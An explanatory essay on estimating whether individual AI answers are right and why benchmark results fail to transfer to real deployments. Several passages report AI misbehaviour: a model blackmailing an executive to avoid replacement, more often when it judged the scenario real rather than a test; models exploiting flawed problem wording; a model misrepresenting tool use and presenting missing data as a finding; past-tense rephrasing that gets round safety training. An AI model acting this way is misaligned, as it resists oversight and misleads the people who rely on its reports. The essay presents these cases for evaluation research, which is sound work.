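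## Can one tell whether this particular answer is right?

Conformal methods turn a score for each answer into a guarantee about a population of answers. A user with a single answer wants to know how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Sometimes the user can also check the answer directly, without the score. For example, a date of birth given as 31 February must be wrong.

### Declining to answer

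Suppose a system answers 1,000 legal questions, 800 of them correctly, and gives each answer a confidence score. Its owner considers using only the answers that score above a cutoff and sending the other questions to a lawyer, which is a form of abstention. The table shows five possible cutoffs. Coverage here means the share of questions for which the system's answer is used, not the chance that a conformal set contains the right answer.

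| Coverage | Errors among the answers used | Error rate | Error rate in the last 200 answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 200 | 2% | 2% |
| 40% | 16 of 400 | 4% | 6% |
| 60% | 46 of 600 | 7.7% | 15% |
| 80% | 106 of 800 | 13.3% | 30% |
| 100% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 47% |

A plot of the error rate against coverage is called a risk-coverage curve. An owner who tolerates a 5% error rate can let the system answer a little over 40% of the questions. If the scores carried no information about which answers are right, the error rate would be about 20% in every row, and abstaining would not lower it.

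Each point on the curve is still an average. At 60% coverage the error rate is 7.7%, but answers that barely passed the cutoff have an error rate of 15%. Someone relying on one of those answers needs the second figure, the local error rate for answers with similar scores.

Researchers often summarise a set of scores by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scores in the table, treated as five levels, have an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC measures only ranking, so a system that gave every answer a confidence of 80% would have an AUROC of 0.5 even though it would be perfectly calibrated on these questions.

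A predictor with a high AUROC over a whole test can also be uninformative about the questions a particular user asks. The system in the opening example is right on 99% of routine questions and 59% of unusual ones. A predictor that knows only which type a question belongs to has an AUROC of 0.88 over the whole test. Among the unusual questions alone, its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot help someone who asks those questions tell right answers from wrong ones.

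Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, argue that being able to predict a model's failures can matter more than a good average. They compare a self-driving car that always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night with one that performs better overall but fails at random. The first is safer, because a person can take the wheel at night. Their benchmark therefore pairs a model with a predictor of its errors and measures the share of questions the pair can handle within a fixed error limit.

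### Would other training data have changed the prediction?

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, proposed a way to audit single predictions from a model that someone has already trained. Their question is how much a prediction would have changed if the training data had been a different sample from the same population. Chemists' ensembles answer this by training many models on random samples of the data. To avoid that cost, Schulam and Saria directly estimate the parameters that each new dataset would give:

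θ* ≈ θ − H⁻¹L(w − 1).

Here θ is the list of trained parameters, and w counts how often each training item appears in the new dataset. L records how strongly each item pulls on each parameter, and H measures how firmly all the data together hold the parameters in place. The auditor repeats the calculation many times, makes a prediction with each resulting set of parameters, and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

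For large datasets, the square of that score is roughly

Σ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ),

where rᵢ is the model's error on training item i, and k measures how similar that item is to the new input x. If the model's errors on similar items had been twice as large, the score would double. It also tends to be larger where the training data say little about the parameters that matter for x. The audit thus combines a domain check with a local error rate, and it takes its measure of similarity from the model instead of from the raw descriptors.

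Schulam and Saria tested the audit on eight datasets with a small neural network. On most of them, it detected large errors better than three alternatives, but its performance varied greatly. It worked well for the energy efficiency of buildings, but no method reached an AUROC of 0.56 for the output of a power plant. The power plant errors may have come mainly from measurement noise, which resampling can't predict. The audit also takes a lot of computation for large models, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. Schulam and Saria suggested approximations but did not test them.

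### A model's stated confidence

The simplest method with a language model is to ask it how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Each answer received a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average penalty is the Brier score. A model that states 90% gets 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% gets an average of 0.1875.

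Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mostly because it was overconfident. The test was small, and some questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Newer models have since replaced the leaders. Still, the results show that a user can't assume a stated confidence of 90% means the same thing from two models, even from the same company.

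Stated confidence can be much further off when the task is long and hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state that chance. The researchers dropped eight problems that already had solutions and five with defective wording. For the other 87, the average stated chance was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time.

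The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems (24%) that it gave a 75% or higher chance of solving, compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician who can make only 17 attempts should therefore choose problems by rank and ignore the percentages. One could also replace each percentage with the observed success rate for problems with similar ratings. The model solved three of the eight problems that it rated between 80% and 89%, which suggests a true rate of about 38%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 69%, and the corrected figure applies only to problems like these.

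Confidence may also reflect how hard a task is without revealing whether a particular run will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examined small agents doing simulated household tasks. Across attempts at different tasks, the agents' confidence had an AUROC of about 0.8. Among attempts at the same task, it was 0.66 and 0.45, and both confidence intervals came close to or included 0.5. Even the number of steps taken so far can look like a good predictor, because failed attempts differ in length from successful ones.

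### Predicting success from the task

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on a given task, usually before the system receives it. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed the idea in 2022. To build one, a developer runs the system on many test items, marks each result right or wrong, and trains the assessor to predict the marks from features of the items. The assessor doesn't read the system's output, so a persuasive wrong answer can't affect its prediction, but it also can't detect a mistake in this particular answer.

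People also do poorly. In a quiz cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, human forecasters barely beat guessing when they predicted which questions GPT-4 would get right. Simple assessors do little better. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 for each of 41 language models, using numerical summaries of the text of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Most were close to chance, and a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs of language model and assessor could answer a fair share of questions with at most 20% errors, but that share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was almost zero at limits below 5%. Results were worse on a second benchmark that the assessors were not trained on.

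Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, obtained better results by describing what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one would expect the system to fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

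The assessor used these ratings, plus a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. The table compares it with two assessors that worked from the wording of the questions. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. Both figures are averages over 15 language models, weighted by the models' accuracy.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
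|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

Predicting the average test score for every question would give an AUROC of 0.5. Ratings of demands therefore improve on the average, and their AUROC falls less on unfamiliar material than that of the alternatives. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, it fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Like most leading models now, o1 reasons at length before answering, so its figures are probably the better guide to current systems.

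The variety of the questions may also explain part of the success. Twenty benchmarks include both very easy and very hard questions, and an assessor can score well by telling these apart. Even the crude summary of the words reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, although similar methods were near chance within MMLU-Pro. An assessor will probably do less well for a lawyer whose questions are all of one type.

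Microsoft's *ADeLe*, written about the same research after it appeared in *Nature*, reports that the method predicts results on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o got 71% of the original questions right, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate on them.

### The predictor's record has to transfer too

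An assessor has its own test record, and someone must decide whether that record applies to the case at hand. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a predictor that monitors a coding agent's run and stops it once confidence in the predicted outcome is high enough. Using 4,989 runs by ten agents on 500 software repairs, Cao trained the predictor on some of the agents and tested it on others.

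The errors in the predictor's confidence were similar in size for most agents, but two were larger and persisted however Cao divided the data. Even after a correction for how often each agent succeeded overall, the predictor overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. A company that trusted the predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 would stop some runs that were going to succeed.

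Cao tried to reproduce the two errors on another benchmark and couldn't. For success, the predictor was never confident enough there to make a decision. So the errors may be specific to these agents on the original benchmark, and a company installing a new agent would have to test the predictor again on its own tasks. That requires runs whose outcomes the company already knows, which it would also need to measure the agent's error rate directly.

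### Agreement between repeated answers

Another common approach is to ask a model the same question many times and trust the answer if most of the replies agree. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, applied a formal version of this to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They ran it 30 times on each of 150 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. For each problem, they used the first ten runs to pick a leading answer and the other 20 to test whether the model gave that answer more than half the time.

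The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, which grows whenever a run gives the leading answer and shrinks whenever it doesn't. If the model gives the leading answer at most half the time, the bets are fair or worse, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test issues a certificate when the stake reaches 20. With the bets used in the experiment, ten runs in a row that give the leading answer are enough.

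The test issued certificates for 36 of the 150 problems (24%). Yet the average margin, the share of runs that gave the leading answer minus the share that didn't, was −0.15, which means that on average only about 42% of runs gave the leading answer. The table groups the problems by how closely the first ten runs agreed.

| Agreement in the first ten runs | Problems | Average margin in later runs | Share with a certificate |
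|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 60 | −0.70 | 0% |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 37 | −0.34 | 3% |
| Over 50%, up to 70% | 16 | −0.14 | 6% |
| Over 70%, up to 90% | 11 | +0.74 | 73% |
| Over 90% | 26 | +0.97 | 100% |

Nearly all the certificates went to the 37 problems with the most agreement. These certificates are correct, because each one concerns a single problem, and the model did keep giving the same answer on those problems. But they aren't evidence that it does so on AIME problems in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe call the claim about one problem "realized reliability" and the claim about the average over problems "population reliability". The 5% limit on false certificates applies only to the realized claim.

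Running the model more often on the same problem doesn't support the population claim. If two runs on one problem have a correlation of ρ, then n runs tell us as much about the average over problems as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

runs on separate problems. The estimate of ρ was 0.48, so 30 runs on one problem are worth about two, and no number of runs would be worth much more. With a fixed number of runs, the most precise estimate of the average comes from running each problem once. A version of the test that accumulated evidence across problems issued no certificate. And as Milletarì and Kundu point out, even unlimited attempts can't correct a benchmark whose mix of tasks is unrepresentative.

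Agreement on one problem also doesn't show that the answer is correct. The fixed system described earlier gets the same 590 of 1,000 unusual questions right on every run, but it also repeats its wrong answers to the other 410, so the test would certify all 1,000. In the AIME experiment, the most common answer was correct for only 38% of the problems. The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), which leaves little room for reasoning, so this figure doesn't measure what current models can do. But a model that has learned a wrong formula may use it on every run.

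Sometimes the runs aren't separate attempts, because the program saves computation by generating the first part of the reasoning once and continuing every run from it. Agreement among them then shows only which answer tends to follow from that opening, and another opening might produce a different one.

### Answers that come with a witness

For some tasks, a user can check the answer instead of predicting whether it is wrong. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a witness, which is evidence that a much simpler program can use to confirm that the answer is right.

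Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. Both are multiples of 18, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18. To show that no larger number divides both, the program also supplies 4 and −5. Any number that divides 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so it can't exceed 18. The user can check the answer with these few lines of arithmetic, without knowing how the program found it.

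A "no" can also have a witness. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables with no enemies at the same table. A seating plan is the witness for "yes". If no plan exists, some odd number of guests must form a ring in which each is an enemy of the next, and that ring is the witness for "no". Alternating between the two tables around the ring would seat the last guest with the first, who is an enemy. With three tables, a plan is just as easy to check, but an odd ring no longer proves that no plan exists, and a short witness for "no" may be hard to find.

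The system's record matters far less once its answers pass such a check. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is right, whatever the system's record. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, the record still matters. For example, if a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, an accepted answer from a system that is right 1% of the time has a 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 50%, chance of being right. For a system that is right 10% of the time, the chance is 92%.

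### Machine-checked proofs

Proof checkers come close to this standard in mathematics. In the formal language Lean, each step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check is the same whether a professor or an unreliable AI system wrote the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a system from the company Axiom translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step.

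OpenAI's 2026 releases show how much this can matter. In August, the company published solutions to ten major mathematics problems, produced by an internal version of its model Astra. The model also produced a Lean proof for each one, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that this release contained 722 papers in 372 groups and that the model had been given about 4,000 problems.

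If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced results for about 9% of them. OpenAI also shared Lean proofs on GitHub, and that percentage is irrelevant for a paper with a checked proof. Readers of a paper without one need an expert to check the argument, or they have to rely on the model's record. An expert can overlook a wrong sign in a long calculation. Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps, but it would accept a correct proof of a statement that has the wrong sign.

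A proof checker also ends the regress that arises when one AI system judges another. If a company has a second system judge the first one's answers, and the judge is right about 95% of test answers, the company still has to ask whether the judge is right about the answer at hand. Adding a third system to judge the second would raise the same question again. Trust that a Lean proof establishes its formal statement doesn't depend on such an average, because Lean's kernel applies the same short list of rules to every proof. The kernel could contain a bug, but people can read its code and recheck a proof with an independently written kernel.

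### Does the formal statement match the question?

A checked proof establishes exactly what its formal statement expresses, which may not be what the user wanted to know. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true because there are no such primes.

Khaitan and colleagues met this problem in their study of conjectures. Besides the nine solutions they counted, the model gave formally correct answers to two problems by exploiting faults in their wording. One problem allowed a quantity to be zero, which made an equation impose no condition. The other left out a technical requirement of the original problem. Both answers had Lean proofs, but neither resolved the question the mathematicians had intended to ask.

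Lean's mathematical library also lacks many of the objects that geometric analysts use, so for some of the harder solutions, Khaitan and colleagues wrote the missing geometric facts into the formal statement as assumptions. Lean verified that the conclusion follows if those facts hold, but an expert still has to confirm that they do. The counterexamples didn't have this weakness, because each one was an explicit object whose properties Lean could verify in full.

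To compare the formal statements with the originals, the researchers had one AI model translate the Lean code back into English and another look for discrepancies. This process found two faults in earlier drafts. One statement lacked a change of scale, so one of its assumptions could never have held, and another had lost part of its conclusion. The process then passed all 13 final versions, including those of the two problems with faulty wording, so it evidently tested the code against the questions as written rather than as intended. The two models can also make mistakes, so their verdicts need checking in turn. This is a smaller problem than before, because a person can read a one-page statement much more easily than a thousand-line proof.

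### Tasks without a cheap check

Simple programs can't conclusively check most of the answers people want from AI systems. They can't confirm from a chest X-ray that a patient has pneumonia, and properly checking a summary of a 300-page contract requires reading the contract. Partial checks are more common. If a repaired payroll program passes 50 tests, it is right on those 50 cases, but whether it is right on the next payslip depends on how well the tests represent the payroll. A radiologist who reviews the system's reading of an X-ray also provides only a partial check, because radiologists make errors too, and may make more of them on the same images that the system is most likely to misread.

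Checking also has to happen in time to prevent harm. A mathematician can hold back a proof until the kernel accepts it, but if an agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong address, inspecting the run afterwards is too late. A company can require approval before each payment, and a simple program can confirm that the amount and account number match an invoice, though this doesn't show whether the invoice is genuine.

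When nobody can check a step beforehand, the company has only a predicted chance of error, and small chances add up over a run. The most confident fifth of the answers in the first table had an error rate of 2%. If each step an agent takes carries that risk and the errors are independent, a run of 100 steps has an 87% chance of at least one mistake.

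## Why do test results on AI systems fail to carry over to particular uses?

To estimate the risk in a run of 100 steps, a company needs an error rate for each step, and it usually takes that rate from a test. The rate carries over only if the company's tasks and users resemble those in the test, it uses the same system the testers ran, and the testers scored the results correctly. The system must also behave the same way during the test as it does outside it, and the inputs must not have been chosen for their difficulty.

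The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI models perform in tests and how they behave in use. It cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Even a very reliable system would make some mistakes in that many interactions, so this finding confirms that the gap exists but doesn't show how large it is.

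### The tasks differ

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks. People graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On the work tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, so an employer who used the index to choose between them would have missed this 17-point gap.

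These percentages measure how much of a grading checklist the work satisfied, not how likely it was to be acceptable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October in which the two leading models also averaged 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A benchmark that supplied finished data and asked only for an analysis could not have exposed this mistake.

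Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. Clearly defined tasks tend to be more common in benchmarks because they are easier to grade. But Epoch is only one employer, and its October round had just 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models might rank differently on another employer's tasks.

A buyer can at least check whether a benchmark includes the kind of task they have in mind. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for this. The user describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it in different formats. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks for similar ones, and a language model removes the obviously irrelevant results.

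Another automatic judge rated 89% of the top 20 results as at least partly relevant when the query was a broad topic, such as law, but 56% when it was a concrete application, such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may contain few items relevant to such specific uses. The search also found far fewer items when the query changed from programming in Python to programming in Go, another language. A high programming score may therefore mostly reflect performance in Python.

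Even relevant items can give conflicting results. Models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when completing passages on the same subject. The tool can't show which format is closer to the user's own use. It also doesn't show how often each kind of item would come up in practice, which the user would need to calculate an expected error rate.

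Public benchmarks do not test some capabilities at all. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Developers privately test some of these capabilities, but reweighting the public scores gives no information about them.

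### The users differ

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model has no reliability of its own. In traditional software engineering, reliability is the probability that a service works without failure under stated conditions of use. Two people running the same program face different failure rates if only one of them often enters the inputs that trigger a fault.

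Zhao illustrates this with a 1984 study of faults in large IBM software products. About a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many failures as fixing 100 of these obscure ones (0.2 a year compared with 0.02). A tester who counts the faults fixed could therefore report great progress when users would hardly notice a difference.

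The operational profile, a standard idea in software testing, records how often each kind of request occurs in use. For language models, Zhao adds a second layer, which records how often users word the same request in different ways. The failure rate for a group of users is then

Σ P(request) × Σ P(wording | request) × P(failure | wording).

Suppose a support system fails on 2% of refund requests written in full sentences and 20% of those written in short fragments. If a tenth of customers write in fragments, the failure rate for refund requests is 3.8%. If 60% do, it is 12.8%, even though every customer wants the same thing. Wording can have a far larger effect. Zhao cites a study in which changing only the format of the prompt moved the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model, by up to 76 percentage points. The study didn't measure how often real users write in the formats that caused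 trouble.

Users also differ in what they count as a failure. A refusal to answer may annoy a novelist but reassure hospital staff. Zhao therefore proposes a written record for each reliability claim and illustrates it with a hypothetical billing service.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Users and service | Customers of a billing assistant that can look up policies but can't change accounts |
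| One unit of use | One billing dispute, ending in an answer, a referral to staff, abandonment or a limit on turns |
| Failure | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Conditions of use | How often each kind of dispute occurs, and how often customers phrase it in each way |
| Grading | Experts check a sample of cases to estimate how often the automatic grader is wrong |
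| Dependence | The conversation resets between disputes, and the record notes shared customers and incidents |
| Requirement | The 95% upper limit on the failure rate must be below 2.5% |
| Result | Estimate 1.8%, upper limit 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance |
| Validity | Versions of the service and the grading rules, a review date, and changes that require a new assessment |

The estimate of 1.8% would have passed, but it was based on too few conversations. If the conversations were independent and 1.8% failed, the company would need about 1,500 to bring the upper limit below 2.5%. It would need more if many came from the same customers.

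Zhao presents the record as a research proposal and hasn't tested the whole method. Companies may also lack the data for it, because some groups of users are small and privacy rules limit what a company can store. The record also describes a population of customers, so the reference class problem remains for a customer with an unusual dispute.

Testers often avoid the cost of recruiting people by having another language model play the user. Caban describes a study that compared these simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rates on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE)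 than for speakers of Standard American English, so a company with many AAVE-speaking customers would have less reason to trust a simulated result.

### The system changes after the test

A customer uses a model together with hidden instructions, document search, filters and software that decides which model answers each request. A company can change any of these, including the model, without changing the product's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly distinguished prime numbers from other numbers 84% of the time, but the June version did so 51% of the time.

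A benchmark may also miss a change that matters to users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. A company that adjusted its assistant's tone and reran the usual benchmark would not have detected the increase in errors.

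Surrounding software can improve results too. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's share of acceptable projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. But the newer models also had better software for managing their work, according to the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's developers, quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A client who uses the same model with simpler software may not reach the 16.1% rate, and the two published figures don't show how much of the gain came from the model.

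Retesting after every change is expensive, so Zhao suggests frequent light checks, with a full assessment after any important change. A company that reran 200 of its own questions after each update would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%. It could easily miss a fall to 93%, although that would mean 40% more errors.

### The score is wrong

Caban cites a review of ten widely used benchmarks for agents that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. In one test of airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Suppose another agent scores 60% on such a test. If it passes all the tasks that require no action, its other passes make up only 22% of the test, out of the 62% that requires action. Its success rate on tasks that require action is therefore about 35%. That rate is the relevant one for a customer who wants to change a flight, because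 the agent has to act to change it.

Graders also make errors. If two graders each pass 90% of the work at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without having looked at any of it. Researchers use statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share may differ in the field as a whole. Some tests also don't need the statistic, because a fixed rule decides whether the agent passed. Such a rule is consistent, but it can still be wrong, as it was for the agent that did nothing.

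Caban also proposes combining the losses from each stage of an evaluation by multiplying the fractions that remain. If task design preserves 70% of what the test should measure, simulated users 80% and grading 75%, the result retains 42%. This is a useful warning that faults accumulate, but Caban presents it only as a rule of thumb. Nobody has measured the grading figure for any of the five test set-ups Caban applied the model to. Errors at different stages can also cancel out, for instance when a grader is too lenient and a simulated user too difficult.

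Carefully made benchmarks also have faults. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes Epoch's revision of its own advanced mathematics test. Models' scores rose after the corrections, so the old scores had understated their ability. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed other benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked enough information to judge four.

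Scores can also be too high when a test's questions are public, because developers may have trained their models on them or on similar ones. GDPval is a test of professional work in 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, extended it with new items that it keeps private. Five models scored between 13 and 27 points lower on the extended test.

| Model | Original test | Extended test |
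|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The model that scored lowest of the five on the original test scored highest on the extended one, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.2. The new items may be harder, which would explain a general fall in scores. But a buyer who used the public score would have given last place to the model that did best on the new items.

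### The system may recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human comparison group. Both the models and the people were better at classifying agents' transcripts than ordinary chats.

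A system that recognizes a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had models manage the email of a fictional company that planned to replace them. The models could try to prevent this by blackmailing an executive. In one version, the instructions asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

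Anthropic didn't randomly assign whether the model believed it was being tested, so that belief may not account for the whole difference. For example, whatever inclined the model to behave well in a run might also have made it more likely to call the situation a test. The scenario was also contrived, and neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

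A test could be misleading even if the system recognises only some of the items as tests. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test items, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its rate in use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%.

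One response is to build tests from real usage data, a method OpenAI researchers described in December 2025. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the last reply, and had a newer model write a new one. Models treated these conversations as tests less often than they did OpenAI's usual test prompts. The method also exposed an unexpected fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information.

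Testing on usage data also brings the mix of tasks closer to what users ask. It works less well for long conversations, because the earlier replies came from the old model and users might have responded differently to the new one. Agents are even harder to test this way, because a tester can't replay a task that sent emails or made payments without either repeating those actions or building a simulation, which the agent might recognise.

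### Someone chooses the inputs

A test score measures performance on items the testers chose, and the tasks users bring aren't a random sample of those items. An accountant who can handle ordinary tax returns will ask an AI system about the confusing ones. As systems improve, people may also give them harder work, so a firm's failure rate could stay the same for years even if the system did better each year on any fixed set of tasks.

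Attackers choose inputs because they expect the system to fail on them. According to Bengio and colleagues, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. If one wording in 100 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 wordings has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The average failure rate over ordinary requests can't be used to estimate this risk. Zhao therefore excludes attackers from the reliability record and calls for a separate security assessment that would consider the worst inputs an attacker could find.

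Testers select inputs too, and their choices can make a system look worse than it will be in use. Many benchmarks consist of difficult questions because easy ones don't distinguish between good models. A user who asks mostly easy questions can expect a lower error rate than the one measured on the benchmark. This is the reverse of the help desk's problem, and the same weighting can correct for it.

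Epoch's study has this kind of selection effect. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. In the November round, no model met the staff standard on any task, but at least one task that a model could usually do had already been removed. The result is good evidence about the remaining tasks, but it understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

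### When have test results carried over?

The chart task is also an example of a test that led to successful use. After Fable 5.1 passed it, Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work. Epoch had taken the task from its own work, and its own staff judged whether the charts were good enough. The task was also narrow, and a person could see at a glance whether a chart was acceptable. These conditions avoided most of the problems above, since the tasks, users and standard of success were the same in the test and in use. This is only one case, though, and "most of the time" does not give an error rate.

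Rankings can carry over when scores don't. FrontierMath's corrections raised models' scores but left their order broadly similar, probably because a faulty problem tends to hurt every model. A mathematician who used the old test to pick a model would therefore have chosen reasonably well but underestimated how many problems it could solve. The revised test still covered the same kind of mathematics, however, and the order did change when researchers altered the format of the questions about Hinduism and when Mercor added private items to GDPval. Rankings can also differ between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who has to rely on a published ranking should therefore use the one for software engineering,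 though even that ranking doesn't show how often the model will fail on their own code.

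## What would a safety case have to show about one deployment or one action?

A programmer can usually undo a model's mistake, but some actions are irreversible. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to delete archived records that the hospital no longer has to keep. Most files have a copy elsewhere, so staff can restore any that the agent deletes by mistake. Then the agent proposes to delete the only copy of 40,000 patients' scans, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

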